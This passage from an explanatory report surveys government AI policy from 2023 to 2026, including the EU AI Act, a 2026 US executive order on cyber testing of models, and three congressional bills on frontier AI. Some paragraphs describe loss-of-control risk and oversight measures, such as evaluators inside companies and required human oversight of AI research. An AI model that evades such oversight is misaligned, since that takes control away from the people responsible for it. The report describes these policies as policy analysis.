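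| China's interim rules, July | National security, the public interest and healthy development of AI | No | Yes, within China |
| Executive Order 14110, October | The speed of AI progress | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Risks from the most capable models | No, but it mentions deliberate harm and biotechnology | No |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December | Common market rules and protection of health, safety and rights | Yes, in the final text | No, its duties for these models began in 2025 |

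In 2023, no measure that named weapons changed a chatbot already in use. One reason is that no government had a law limiting how much help with chemistry a chatbot could give a novice. Italy and China could act quickly on other concerns because they already had laws on personal data and online content. Another reason is that the people most worried about catastrophic misuse were usually talking about future models. Amodei spoke of a risk two to three years away, and neither the commitments nor the American computing threshold applied to existing systems.

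Several responses would probably have happened without any public alarm. The GDPR had applied since 2018, and the AI Act was already in negotiation. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly because officials feared that China would use them to develop weapons. The Biden administration also published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for AI, that month, so it might well have issued some kind of order anyway.

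Governments also did not concentrate on what the public feared most. They emphasised biological weapons, but few Britons in Public First's surveys had heard of concerns that AI could be used to make them. If voters had set the agenda, deepfakes and jobs would probably have come first. Discussions among security officials, researchers and company executives probably explain the emphasis on biology better. Public alarm could still have made politicians more willing to listen to these groups, as Blumenthal's and Sunak's remarks suggest, even if it did not determine which weapon the politicians worried about.

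### What remained by the end of 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An order published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that later international summits also turned from safety towards investment and adoption.

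Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias. Weaponised AI therefore remained a concern there after the wider focus on safety had faded. The American counterpart, founded after Biden's order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

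The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, are among the few binding rules that came out of the debates of 2023. A code of practice published shortly before they took effect sets out four dangers for developers of the most powerful models to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Washington returned to the subject in 2026 because of one model's hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in the White House's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced the model, Mythos. On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not mention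 biological weapons, and its provisions on frontier models may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

A voluntary agreement followed in September, when six companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, shows how little legal force the agreement had. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

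Campaigners and some lawmakers wanted more. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards, citing that summer's incidents with AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts and "rising public concern". Public alarm was again part of the argument, but this time the groups could point to actual break-ins. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearings, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

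*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much like the licence Altman proposed in 2023. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

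The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. These last measures address loss of control more than attackers. Unlike the other two bills, the draft has a Republican backer, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.
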